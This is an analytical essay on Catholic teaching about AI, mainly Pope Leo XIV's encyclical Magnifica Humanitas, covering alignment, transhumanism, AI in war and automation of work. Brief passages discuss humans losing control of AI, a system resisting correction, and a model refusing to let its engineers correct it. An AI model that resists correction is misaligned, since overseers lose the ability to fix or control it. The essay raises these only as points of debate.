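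Its main subject is how people live with being finite. The commission defines transhumanism as the belief that people should use science and technology to overcome their biological limits, especially ageing and death. Posthumanism goes further by denying that there is a distinct human form worth preserving and dissolving the boundary between people and machines. The commission considers transhumanism presumptuous and sees a wish to escape in posthumanism.

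Suppose a company sells an implant that triples a person's memory. A woman with early dementia gets one so she can keep recognising her children. A healthy lawyer gets one because his colleagues have them and he is falling behind. The commission's objections apply mainly to the lawyer's case. It argues that transhumanists start from resentment of the human condition and make people without enhancements look superfluous. It also fears a division between a superior humanity and a primitive one, and asks who would have the power to decide who belongs to which.

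The last two objections do not depend on theology. The first rests on motive, which is hard to regulate, since the lawyer may not resent being human and may only want to keep his job. The commission asks for a balance between what is technically possible and "humanly sensible" but does not draw a line between treatment and enhancement. A transhumanist could reply that people once accepted infant deaths as part of the human condition too.

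The theologians think the desire to go beyond oneself belongs to human nature, so they do not tell people to be content with their limits. They call this desire *transumanar*, a word from Dante. In their view, only God can satisfy it, by giving people a share in divine life, and technology offers an imitation. An unbeliever can accept their warnings about inequality but not their answer to this desire.

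On disability, the commission improves on *Antiqua et Nova*. It treats dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, so it does not have to list abilities that make people special. The commission uses the phrase "integral humanism" but cites neither Maritain nor Mounier in its 200 notes. It does cite Paul Ricoeur, a philosopher who wrote for Mounier's journal *Esprit*.

### AGI as the theologians saw it

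The commission described AGI as a future technology that could use quantum processors to replace all the computational and operational sides of human intelligence. It was mistaken about the quantum processors, since the leading AI companies were building their systems on conventional chips. It thought AGI was still far off, but it also saw an intense race to build it and criticised those taking part for sometimes lacking caution.

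The commission explains more clearly than the dicasteries did in 2025 how people might lose control of AI. If people deliberately let parts of their own intelligence weaken, they might become unable to control the consequences of AGI. According to a hypothesis the commission reports, they would then ask AI to manage the problems that AI had caused, until the process became irreversible. For example, a government that had handed its electricity grid to AI and stopped training engineers might respond to unexplained blackouts by buying a second system to supervise the first. Each such purchase would be sensible, but it would make returning to human control harder.

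This is a real way to lose control, and the remedy is to keep training the engineers. But training would not help much against a system that resisted correction while its engineers were still competent. The commission mentions that possibility mainly in connection with science fiction, and notes a widespread fear of autonomous entities that might dominate the planet. It also worries that transhumanist dreams can act as "a sort of mass distraction" from the urgent problems of suffering people. That can be true of dreams of immortality, but a reader could easily extend the criticism to warnings about AGI, which are a different matter.

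### What the Vatican took up

By the spring of 2026, some campaigners hoped that Leo's coming encyclical would go further. In *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, published in Compact, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute wrote that the Holy See had so far put little emphasis on catastrophic risks. He called *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* the first magisterial text to mention AGI substantially, but this overstates the document's authority and overlooks *Antiqua et Nova*. He also reported Benanti as saying that people must not proceed with superintelligence, but left out the conditions.

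Jones's best argument was the precedent of human cloning. The Church was one of many institutions that opposed it early on, and the resulting taboo has largely restrained scientists and companies for more than twenty years. A taboo on superintelligence would be harder to maintain. Cloning a person is a definite act that offers little profit, while companies approach superintelligence by improving products that already sell. The Church also rejects human cloning outright, whereas the scientists wanted a ban on superintelligence that could later be lifted. Jones admitted that superintelligence is a contested concept and that the Vatican would not want to speak too soon.

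Much of what the scientists asked for in Rome was already Vatican policy.

| Request in the September 2025 appeal | Vatican position before the encyclical |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents | Leo asked for guidance and regulation, without a ban |
| No life-and-death decisions by AI | Francis demanded this for weapons in 2024, and *Antiqua et Nova* for medical treatment in 2025 |
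| A binding treaty and an independent body to enforce it | Diplomats proposed a supervisory organisation in 2021, and Francis asked for a treaty in 2023 |
| Legal responsibility for people and institutions only | *Antiqua et Nova* held people and companies accountable |
| Independent testing before and after release | Leo asked developers for transparency, with no mention of testing |
| No monopoly on the benefits of AI | Leo criticised the power of a few companies in January 2026 |

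Leo criticized the companies after the appeal, but no evidence shows that the appeal prompted him, and he had older Catholic reasons for the criticism. The scientists' most distinctive request was a conditional ban on superintelligence, a subject his messages on AI from June 2025 to January 2026 do not mention. He turned to the control of powerful AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026.

The Vatican was more willing to host such groups than to adopt their demands. Turner reports in *Pope Leo's AI Moment* that about fifty people from universities, think tanks and technology companies met in Vatican City in October 2025 to respond to Leo's June message and issued their own statement. In July 2026 Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the organisers presented the meeting as an outgrowth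 of the encyclical.

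## Magnifica Humanitas on power, alignment and human limits, May 2026

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV worries more about the people who control AI, and about whether anyone else can object, than about machines that nobody can control. The scientists who appealed to him in September 2025 feared such machines. The encyclical runs to roughly 42,000 words, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). It has 245 numbered paragraphs in five chapters. The first two chapters cover the history and principles of social doctrine. The third is about AI and the hope of surpassing human nature, the fourth about truth, work and freedom, and the fifth about war.

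The Church already had full treatments of AI, among which Leo lists *Antiqua et Nova* first, so he did not set out to write another. His account of the technology and its governance takes up only fifteen paragraphs, and much of its meaning depends on single sentences. Their exact wording is less settled than usual because the Vatican published the encyclical in several modern languages without the official Latin text that had traditionally resolved doubts about translation. InfoVaticana's *The first encyclical without a Latin version reveals a profound transformation* (2026) notes that it is unclear which version is authoritative when they differ. Specialists were still working on the Latin in June, according to the same outlet's *The Latin translation of Magnifica humanitas will not arrive until after the summer* (2026).

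### Babel and Nehemiah

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo XIV compares two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel, who share one language and one technology, build a tower to heaven to secure their power and make a name for themselves. They end up scattered and unable to understand one another. Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, returns to Jerusalem after the exile and finds the walls in ruins. He inspects the damage in silence, calls the families together and gives each a section to rebuild.

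Leo concludes that the main choice is between building for domination and building together, with God at the centre, rather than between accepting and rejecting technology. Suppose two cities buy the same software for allocating school places. One signs the contract in private and sends parents the results. The other lets parents and teachers try the software on last year's applications and change its rules before the city uses it. Both cities bought the same software, but the first is much closer to the domination that Babel represents.

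Leo could have made more of the stories of Nehemiah and the tower of Babel. He writes that Nehemiah did not impose solutions from above. Yet in Nehemiah 5, part of the passage Leo cites, Nehemiah makes rich creditors swear to return the fields and houses they took from the poor. That episode would support Leo's later demand for laws, since a powerful company may not give up control just because someone invites it to listen. In Genesis, God stops work on the tower, and no one reforms it. Leo asks his readers to abandon such towers, but in his paragraphs on AI governance he asks for slower adoption and wider participation, and does not name any civilian system that people should refuse to build.

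### Systems that grow

In paragraph 98, before describing AI, Leo XIV admits that anything he writes about it may soon be out of date and that even its designers have only a limited understanding of how it works. He explains that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, by creating a framework within which the intelligence "grows".

This fairly describes how companies make language models. A programmer who writes tax software decides every rule it follows. The developers of a language model instead set up a huge network of adjustable numbers and feed it text, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the network better at predicting the next word. After enough text, the network may be able to translate a contract or write a program, but nobody wrote the rules it uses. Researchers can trace what some of its billions of numbers do, but they usually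 cannot fully explain a particular answer.

Such ignorance differs from secrecy because a company can publish training data it has hidden, but not an explanation it does not have. Leo proposes a remedy for each problem, though he does not separate them clearly. In paragraph 98 he asks for more scientific research, and elsewhere he asks for checks on companies. The research would be needed even if inspectors had full access to a company's computers.

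The comparison with growing things also helps with assigning blame. A gardener does not design each leaf, but she is responsible if she plants hemlock beside a playground. Developers are likewise responsible for what they choose to train and where they deploy it, even if they cannot foresee everything it will learn.

### What AI lacks

In paragraph 99, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships and have no moral conscience. He says they can simulate understanding but do not understand what they produce, because they lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He describes their learning as a form of statistical adaptation that may be very effective but involves no inner growth. Much of this repeats *Antiqua et Nova*, which denied that AI has moral discernment or authentic relationships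 in a passage that LaPresse (2025) quotes.

Paragraphs 98 and 99 are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows what happens inside these systems, it is not obvious how Leo can know that they neither understand nor feel. His account of understanding partly answers this. By understanding he means something that comes from living with other people, so a system that has had no such life lacks it, whatever researchers may find inside. But whether a system feels pain is a question of fact, and not knowing how it works supports neither answer. To rule pain out, Leo needs a theory of what can have experiences, and he does not argue for one here.

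Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for integral human development, was more cautious at the launch. Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, called it a serious question whether people can speak of consciousness or conscience in the most advanced AI systems. (Italian uses *coscienza* for both.) He saw it as philosophical as well as technical, and still open to various interpretations. He then turned to the Second Vatican Council's teaching that conscience is where a person is alone with God.

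Czerny's speech at the launch does not amend the encyclical. In paragraph 233, Leo XIV writes that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that discerns good from evil. This covers every possible computer, and he evidently expects it to remain true, so the two men's views cannot be reconciled by supposing that Leo was describing present systems and Czerny was thinking of future ones.

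Leo's practical warning about chatbots, in paragraph 100, does not depend on any of this. He grants that simulated friendship can be engaging and sometimes helpful. He fears most that a lonely man will gradually lose the wish for human company, and less that he will mistake a chatbot for a person. Someone who knows he is talking to software could still lose that wish, so labelling the chatbot as artificial would not prevent it.

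### Design, responsibility and pace

In June 2025, Leo XIV wrote that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. In paragraph 104 of the encyclical, he corrects that view considerably, arguing that AI is not morally neutral because every tool embodies choices about what to measure, what to ignore and what to optimise. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who also spoke at the launch, made a similar point in *Discorso di Anna Rowlands* (2026), describing today's technologies as tools that, like language, carry cultures and "moral architectures" with them.

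Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients. It cannot measure sickness directly, so its software ranks patients by how much the hospital spent on them last year. Poor patients who often missed appointments because they could not take time off work cost the hospital less, so the software rates them as healthier than they are. The developers meant no harm, and the nurses use the ranking as intended. The fault is in using spending to measure need. Leo's argument covers this case well, since he wants people to examine a system's design and data as well as its use.

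Leo's claim that no tool is neutral is easy to accept but does not prove much, since a staircase favours people who can climb and even a ramp is not neutral. His stronger claim is that a design contradicts human dignity, even before anyone misuses it, if it treats some lives as less worthy or excludes people without giving them a way to appeal. Critics of a particular system still have to show that its design does either of these things.

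Paragraph 105 defines accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and put right any harm. The hospital would have to identify who chose last year's spending as the measure, and remedy the harm as well as apologize. Leo cites *Antiqua et Nova* for much of this. The demand for a remedy also fills a gap in the Rome Call, which gave people no way to appeal.

In paragraph 106, Leo defends slower adoption "at times" because technology is growing faster than the laws and institutions that should govern it. Czerny made a similar comparison at the launch, saying that the Industrial Revolution changed work and cities gradually, while digital technology can leap ahead within months. Leo does not specify who should decide on a delay or how long it should last. The hospital could sensibly wait until it has compared the ranking with patients' actual illnesses and appointed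 someone to hear complaints. Waiting can also harm patients, since the software may find sick people whom the doctors have missed, and the words "at times" leave room to consider that harm.

Slowing adoption does not necessarily slow development. The hospital could wait a year while the company that sold it the software trained three stronger successors.

### Subsidiarity for technology companies

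In paragraph 71, Leo XIV puts large technology companies at the highest level of digital life because they hold the expertise, the data and the power to decide. The main novelty is that he then uses subsidiarity to make demands of these companies: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data, and ways for people to seek redress. The Vatican's 2025 note had invoked subsidiarity to ask every level of society, from individual users and families upwards, to respond to AI. In paragraph 72, Leo asks states and international bodies to set rules that give schools, universities, religious institutions and local associations a say.

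This application of subsidiarity has a weakness, because the principle protects what smaller communities can do themselves, and a village cannot train an advanced AI model. Communities can still help decide where to use a model and what limits it should have. Leo seems to have this in mind in paragraph 109, where he wants them to be able to make choices and corrections, not merely monitor standards that others have set.

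Leo XIV makes a related argument about data in paragraph 108. Many people contribute to a large body of data, so he thinks private companies should not have sole ownership of it and societies should find ways to manage it as a shared good. A hospital's records, for example, come from thousands of patients. He does not specify what legal form this shared management should take.

### A company that chooses its model's values alone

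Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers intend or, in a wider sense, human values. Leo XIV uses the wider sense in paragraph 107. He does not oppose alignment but thinks it is insufficient if a few people choose the values. Their moral vision would become the "invisible infrastructure" of AI systems, and others would live by it without having discussed it.

Suppose a company's model answers questions for 300 million people in ninety countries. Six conscientious employees in one office spend a year writing the document that sets out the model's values. In it, they instruct the model to encourage users to put their own wishes before their relatives' expectations when the two conflict. When a woman in Manila asks whether she should turn down a job abroad to look after her father, the model gently steers her towards the job. It does the same for thousands of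 others.

Leo addresses paragraph 111 to people like these six employees. He repeats that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, and he compares developers to authors and artists, who must consider the values their works convey. He asks developers to be transparent, to take responsibility for the communities they affect, and to make sure what they are cultivating is a genuine good. The six have been serious, but if the document is secret they have not been transparent, and nobody in Manila had a chance to comment on it. Leo is also too kind to them in comparing them with authors. Readers of a novel know somebody wrote it and can pick up another, while the woman receives advice that seems to come from nobody in particular.

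Under paragraph 107, a year of careful work does not entitle six people to settle the question, even if their advice is good. Leo wants people to be able to discuss the ethical framework openly and judge it by shared standards of social justice. Publishing the document would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents of this kind, but publication would not give the woman a say in what the document contains.

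Paragraph 71 gives the most practical help. An independent body could test whether the model behaves as the document describes, which nobody should assume of a system that developers grew rather than built. The company could tell users that the model leans towards personal choice. Family associations, churches and trade unions in the Philippines could propose changes before the next version, and users who received harmful advice could complain to someone with the power to correct it.

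None of this settles whose view should prevail. Filipinos and Swedes may disagree about what adults owe their parents. Subsidiarity suggests letting different communities set different defaults, but a community might want the model to tell daughters, and never sons, to give up their jobs. Leo would presumably not allow that, since he insists elsewhere in the encyclical on equal rights for women. Most plausibly, dignity sets limits that no consultation can remove, and communities decide within them, though Leo does not spell this out. People also disagree about the limits, and Maritain saw that agreement on rights weakens as soon as two of them conflict. Leo considers euthanasia gravely wrong, while several countries allow it.

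Leo's criticism also assumes that alignment works and the model adopts the values the six employees wrote down. It might instead absorb only some of them, along with tendencies nobody chose. The few would then not be imposing their morality on the world, because they had failed to give it to the model. Letting more people write the document would not solve this problem, since the model could just as easily fail to absorb values everyone had approved.

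### What it would mean to disarm AI

Leo XIV likes the word "disarm", which he had already applied to peace and to the way people speak, and in paragraph 110 he applies it to AI. Disarming AI means freeing it from "armed" competition, which he sees in business as well as in war, as companies and states race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. It also means rejecting the idea that technical power gives a right to govern, and ending monopoly control so that many cultures can discuss and shape the technology. He thinks regulation alone cannot achieve this.

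The race and the monopoly are different problems, and solving one can make the other worse. Suppose three companies are competing to build the most capable model. If a government closes two of them, the race ends but the third has a monopoly. Splitting the three into nine would keep any one company from dominating, but more companies would be racing. An agreement that set the same limits for all of them would avoid this choice, provided somebody could check that they kept to it.

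Leo's disarmament metaphor suggests such an agreement, because countries usually disarm together, through treaties and inspections. He asks for a shared international framework for AI weapons and for stronger international institutions, but paragraph 110 doesn't propose a treaty or inspections to restrain commercial AI. Without them, a company that followed his advice might fall behind less scrupulous rivals. Its managers would be right to raise this concern, although the same concern keeps every competitor in the race.

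Leo's wish to open AI up is also ambiguous. A company can open a model to public debate by explaining its design and accepting outside oversight. It can also publish the model itself for anyone to run, which would weaken monopolies, but nobody could then recall it, even from a group planning mass murder. Leo writes about discussion, debate and the plurality of cultures, so he more likely means public influence than unrestricted copying.

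### Human limits and the wish to surpass them

In paragraphs 115 to 128, Leo XIV criticises transhumanism and the more radical posthumanism, as *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* does, and finds both in the background of some centres of technological power. He compares them to an archipelago of separate islands in one sea, because their supporters disagree about a good deal but share an ambition to overcome the human condition through technology. He thinks these ideas influence politics and investment even when they remain speculative.

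In paragraph 117 he objects on social grounds that if people come to regard the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less desirable. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable. Suppose a drug lets people work well on three hours' sleep. Employers begin to expect workers to take it, and a man who can't because of a heart condition starts to look like a defective worker, even though nobody meant to demean him.

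The danger is real, but enhancement does not in itself create it. Glasses and vaccines improve on nature without making anyone's life count for less. Leo allows for this by distinguishing technology that serves a relational vision of human life from an outlook that devalues limits and promises a purely technical salvation. He is therefore criticizing an attitude, and the same drug could serve either outlook. A government could do more to reduce the danger by forbidding employers to demand the drug than by trying to judge why people take it.

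Leo also defends limits for their own sake, arguing that illness, old age and failure can teach people compassion and show them that others will stand by them. A transhumanist could answer that a nurse's kindness to a dying patient is no reason to preserve the disease. Leo accepts that relieving suffering is right. His better argument, in paragraph 120, is that eliminating suffering entirely would also mean eliminating love and desire, because anyone who loves can be hurt. This is a good reply to people who want a life without any pain, but not to those who want to cure dementia and would still expect to grieve for their friends.

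Leo concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He must mean that nothing should take the place of human beings as the subjects whom technology serves, since he has already granted that AI often exceeds human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. People may still hope to become more than they are, but he thinks the authentic "more than human" comes through God's grace, which Aquinas said exceeds every power of created nature. At the launch, Rowlands called for an "integral humanism" centred on Christ, as a requirement of an integral ecology that cares for the earth and the poor. The phrase is the title of a book by Maritain, whom Rowlands did not mention.

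Leo writes that an error is a flaw to correct in an algorithm, but that in a person it can begin a profound change. Readers who do not believe in grace can still use this contrast. For example, a lender's software may treat a bankruptcy at twenty-two only as a sign of risk, even though the borrower may have learned more about money from it than most other customers ever will.

### AI in war

Before setting out his rules for AI in war, Leo XIV calls the "just war" theory outdated in paragraph 192, because people have used it to justify any kind of war. He keeps the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. Yet his rules for AI also rely on two of the theory's principles, that force must be a last resort and that attackers must spare civilians.

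Leo XIV sets out three criteria in paragraph 199 and draws three requirements from them in paragraph 200. Suppose an army uses software that proposes 200 targets a day. The software has selected one man based on his phone records, and an officer has twenty seconds to approve a strike on the house where the man is sleeping.

| Leo's rule | What it would mean for this strike |
|---|---|
| Criterion: personal responsibility | The officer, the commanders and the people who designed and trained the software all answer for their decisions |
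| Criterion: time for moral judgement | The army may not hurry the officer merely to get through the list |
| Criterion: identifying and protecting civilians | The officer needs to know who the man is and who else is in the house |
| Requirement: traceable decisions | Investigators can later reconstruct why the software proposed the man and what the officer saw |
| Requirement: effective human control | A click is not enough if the officer had no real chance to judge |
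| Requirement: an international framework | Other armies accept common rules that slow the arms race and protect civilians |

Francis declared in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. An army could claim that this strike obeys his rule because a human approved it. Leo rules out that defense by requiring human control to be effective, self-aware and responsible. The officer has the authority to refuse, but with only twenty seconds and a phone record, he has almost no basis for doing so.

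Leo also forbids armies to delegate lethal decisions to "opaque" processes, which could rule out more than he intended. He says in paragraph 98 that the inner workings of current AI systems remain largely unknown, even to their designers. Read strictly, his rule would let such software draw an officer's attention to a man, but the officer would need independent reasons for killing him. The requirement of traceability is difficult to meet for the same reason. A log can record which data the software used and what it recommended, but it may not explain how the data led to the recommendation.

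Leo XIV also holds scientists and investors responsible. In paragraph 209 he warns them that people who look only at their own sector may think their work is morally neutral while it contributes to new forms of violence. For example, an engineer who improves face recognition in poor light might be helping rescue teams, or an army looking for people on a list.

### What is new since *Antiqua et Nova*

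Leo XIV cites the 2025 note when discussing AI's energy and water use, the design of systems, accountability and weapons. He also draws largely the same contrast between people and machines as the note does. But the dicasteries made a long argument about the nature of intelligence, while Leo gives the subject one long paragraph that mostly lists the differences.

The dicasteries had also worried about the power of a few companies. Leo adds the demand that those companies submit to subsidiarity, the criticism of alignment and the call to disarm AI. He also admits more plainly how little anyone knows about the systems' inner workings. He mainly asks who decides about AI, whereas the dicasteries mainly asked what it is, so new technology is less likely to overturn his argument. If researchers proved that a model understood ethics, paragraph 99 would need rewriting, but the company that owned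 the model would need even more oversight, because people would be readier to defer to it.

### Values without a conscience

In paragraph 198, among his rules for war, Leo XIV rejects talk of "artificial moral agents". He argues that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another person, so nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI. Yet in the same paragraph he says it is still important to instil values and "sound judgment" in AI systems, as far as possible, so that they can help people listen to their own consciences. He also wants to allow AI models to "establish appropriate boundaries".

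Aquinas offers a way to reconcile the two, though Leo does not cite him here. Aquinas wrote that a sheep judges a wolf to be dangerous and runs away, but by natural instinct and not by free judgement. A guide dog goes further by refusing its owner's command to walk forward when a car is coming. The dog has set a sound boundary, but if it makes a mistake, people question its trainers and do not accuse the dog of negligence. An AI model could have values in a similar sense, as reliable tendencies to help with some things and refuse others, while the people who trained and deployed it remained responsible.

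This is probably the best reading of the paragraph, but a difficulty remains. A sheep reacts much the same way to every wolf, whereas an AI system with sound judgement would respond well to situations its developers never imagined. Suppose an officer asks a planning system to schedule a strike on a warehouse, and the system declines because the pattern of deliveries suggests that the building is now a field hospital. It has detected a morally important fact and treated it as a reason to refuse. Leo can reply that it is only imitating the judgement of the people whose writings and corrections it learned from. But as the imitation becomes more reliable, his denial that the system itself judges increasingly concerns who is to blame for its actions rather than how it will behave.

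Letting a model refuse does not usually break the rule against handing over irreversible decisions, because the officer can check the building and, if the system was wrong, someone can plan the strike without it. But a refusal can be irreversible too. If a ship's automatic defences do not fire at an approaching object because it might be an airliner, and it turns out to be a missile, nobody will have time to overrule them. For such cases, people have to decide beforehand which mistake they would rather risk, and the machine then carries out their decision.

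The English wording leaves unclear whether the boundaries concern only what a model will do itself or also what it will let people do, and Leo published no Latin text that could settle the question. If the company alone decides which boundaries are "appropriate", it has the power that Leo criticises in paragraph 107. A model that refused to let its engineers correct it would also be setting a boundary, though surely not one that Leo had in mind.

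## Work and automation, from Laborem Exercens to Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV's rules for war concern decisions that nobody may hand to a machine, but his teaching on work also covers tasks that a machine could do well. He still sees a loss when people no longer do them. Popes had defended workers since *Rerum Novarum*, but John Paul II gave the fullest explanation of why losing a job means losing more than a wage.

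### Work as output and as a person's act

In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished two senses of work. The objective sense covers what people produce and the technology they use, while the subjective sense is the activity of a person, who plans, makes decisions and develops by doing so. Suppose an insurance claims handler settles thirty claims a day. Software that settles three hundred does ten times as much work in the objective sense. In the subjective sense, her work includes weighing the evidence, being patient with a man whose house has flooded, and using the skill she has built up over eleven years.

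John Paul II held that work is for man, not man for work, because the value of work comes primarily from the person who does it. In the ancient world free men left manual labour to slaves, but Christians had a reason to reject that ranking, because Jesus spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench. John Paul accepted that some work has more objective value than other work. A hospital may therefore pay a surgeon more than a porter, but it may not treat the porter as a lesser person.

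He also thought that people become "more a human being" through work, even when it is hard. But he recognised that work can also be turned against people, as in the forced labour of concentration camps. In 1981 he warned that automation, more expensive energy and other changes might leave millions of skilled workers temporarily unemployed or in need of retraining. He saw technology as an ally that could become almost an enemy if it took away workers' jobs, or their satisfaction and responsibility at work.

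Two details of his definition matter for AI. First, he counted as work any human activity that people can recognise as such, paid or not, and he wanted grants for mothers who stayed at home with their children, which shows that he did not equate work with employment. Second, he held that only human beings work. Even when a machine seems to do the job and a man only watches over it, the man is the one who works. By this definition, the claims software does no work and is only an instrument that somebody uses.

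### Labour before capital

John Paul II drew from this the principle that labour has priority over capital. He argued that labour is always the primary cause of production and capital only an instrument, since people made every tool, factory and computer by earlier work. His moral argument was that capital is a collection of things, while only a human being is a person. Ownership of the means of production was therefore legitimate, in his view, only if they served labour. He took seriously proposals for workers to own shares and to take part in management and profits, but he thought state ownership was not enough, because officials can monopolise control as thoroughly as private owners. His "personalist argument" was that workers want to know they are working for themselves, and lose that sense when they feel like cogs in a machine moved from above.

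AI makes the first part of the argument harder to defend. John Paul called it an evident truth of historical experience, but throughout that history machines needed workers. If an AI system ran a factory and designed its own successor, the human contribution would mostly be work that people had done long before.

There is a great deal of that earlier work, however. John Paul compared capital to a great workbench built by generations of workers, and AI fits the comparison unusually well. If the insurer's supplier trained its software on the handlers' past decisions, the insurer is using their own work to replace them. John Paul did not discuss such a case, but by his reasoning the handlers have a claim to some of the proceeds. The moral part of the argument still holds, because producing more does not make a thing rank above a person.

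### Keeping pace with machines

*Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges that AI could take over dull tasks, but says that the technology often makes workers who keep their jobs adapt to the speed of machines (paragraph 67). It can also deskill them, subject them to automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks.

Suppose the insurer keeps its handlers at first. The software drafts every decision, a handler has ninety seconds to approve it, and a clock records any delay. After two years she approves three hundred claims a day but can no longer assess a flooded house alone. Her pay is the same, and the company's output has risen tenfold. An economist looking at pay, output and staff numbers would find no loss, but under John Paul's distinction the handler's loss of skill counts as one.

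In the next three paragraphs the Vatican departments discussed people who lose their jobs. They feared that human labour might lose its economic value, and they wanted AI to assist human judgement, not replace it. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint about repetitive tasks. If approving drafts all day is degrading, the quickest remedy is to automate the approval too, which eliminates the job. The insurer could instead give its handlers the difficult claims and distressed customers, as the departments would clearly prefer, but this works only as long as people handle such claims better than AI does. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a sympathetic commentary, Levin thinks automation is already shifting from deskilling workers to replacing them.

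### What Leo XIV asks of employers and governments

Leo XIV quotes the complaint about deskilling in paragraph 150, then discusses job losses at greater length than the note did. In paragraph 152 he welcomes technology that relieves people of exhausting, repetitive or dangerous tasks, but says that protecting employment opportunities must remain "the general rule" and that the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs. A general rule allows exceptions, and he condemns sacrificing jobs for profit rather than every redundancy. An insurer that must automate to avoid bankruptcy is therefore in a different position from one that automates to raise its dividend.

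In paragraph 156 he asks that innovation meet social criteria. Whenever a firm introduces automation or AI, it should take verifiable measures, which someone outside the company can check, to protect employment, retraining and workers' participation. Training should be open to everyone, so that individuals do not bear the whole cost of adapting, and companies should count the quality of work as one measure of their success. The insurer might have to publish how many handlers it will keep, pay the others while they train, and let staff representatives change the plan before the software goes live.

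Leo XIV writes in paragraph 149 that financial assistance may be needed in emergencies but cannot be the sole response, since the goal is for people to live with dignity through their own work. He also calls for progressive redistribution, new rights of access to essential goods, and higher taxes on those who have more. He thinks justice concerns every stage of economic activity, including how firms design jobs, so he does not want politicians to wait until wealth has been produced and only then share it out.

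In paragraph 159, Leo XIV wants gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up the value of what an economy produces, to be used alongside measures of how laws affect the dignity of work, inequality and the environment. Levin points out that a trillion and one dollars for Elon Musk would count for more in GDP than $10,000 for each of the 100 million neediest Americans. John Paul called the just wage the key means of checking whether an economic system is just. Governments could learn little from that check in an economy where few people earned wages, so Leo is right to look for other measures, though he does not explain how to measure the dignity of work.

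### Whether protecting jobs hurts the poor

Several economists and policy analysts share Leo XIV's concern for the poor but think his remedies would harm them. Abbott (2026), in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, points out that poor households spend more of their income on necessities, so they gain most when automation makes food, medical services or legal information cheaper. He also warns that rules to protect workers tend to protect those who already have jobs and shut out people looking for a first chance, who are more likely to be young, disabled or without qualifications. The Spanish economist Benito Arruñada, in The Objective's *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026), agrees with the pope that employment gives people identity and participation as well as income. But he argues that protecting a worker is different from protecting the worker's job, and that firms facing badly designed obligations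 will raise prices, hire fewer people or automate something else.

ITIF, a technology think tank, puts the case more sharply in *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026). It accuses Leo of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes over is lost to people. Tractors replaced farm workers and self-service lifts replaced lift operators, and society became richer. ITIF argues that productivity can grow only slowly if AI has to protect employment.

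The encyclical offers an answer to part of this criticism. Leo XIV asks for the protection of employment opportunities and for retraining. Retraining would be pointless if everyone stayed in the same post, so his request does not fit ITIF's reading that he wants governments to ensure that nobody ever loses a job to AI. His rule can also accommodate Levin's example of trucks. More than two million Americans drive large trucks, and crashes involving them kill over 5,000 people a year. A haulier that adopts safer self-driving trucks has a reason besides profit, and Leo accepts that machines should take over dangerous tasks, though he would still ask what happens to the drivers.

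Abbott's warning about outsiders is harder to answer. Leo wants protective measures with every introduction of automation, and the paperwork would burden a firm of six people much more than a multinational. He could meet the objection by placing most of the duty on governments, as he does for training, and by exempting small firms, an option he does not mention.

The appeal to tractors is weaker than it looks. ITIF argues that people would not run out of things to buy even if incomes rose by 500%. That shows there will be demand for goods, but not that firms will need people to produce them. Displaced farm workers found jobs in factories and offices because no machine could do those jobs, whereas AI may be able to do the jobs that new demand creates. Economists can answer that firms would still hire people as long as computing power was scarce, because they would reserve computing power for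 the tasks where it helped most. But those jobs might not pay enough to support a family, which was John Paul's standard for a just wage.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, wants governments to steer the industry away from imitating people and towards tools that extend what nurses, electricians and teachers can do. He doubts that redistribution can repair the damage afterwards, because four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top. But governments chose to redistribute little over that period, so the record doesn't show that generous redistribution fails. His proposal also depends on people remaining better than AI at something important, and his statement that AI has yet to show genuine creativity was hard to maintain after the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026. His case is stronger for poor countries,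 where a decent job is often the only reliable way out of poverty and no government could pay everyone a comfortable income.

### Employment in late 2026

American figures for late 2026 do not show mass unemployment. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report* (PBS News, 2026). The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, but *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) treats the drop as ordinary monthly noise and notes that unemployment fell to 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025. Goldman Sachs considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects another year in which firms hire and dismiss few people, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

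The low rate of hiring may conceal an effect of AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 were 3% to 8% below their average since 2021, but entry-level postings overall hardly changed.

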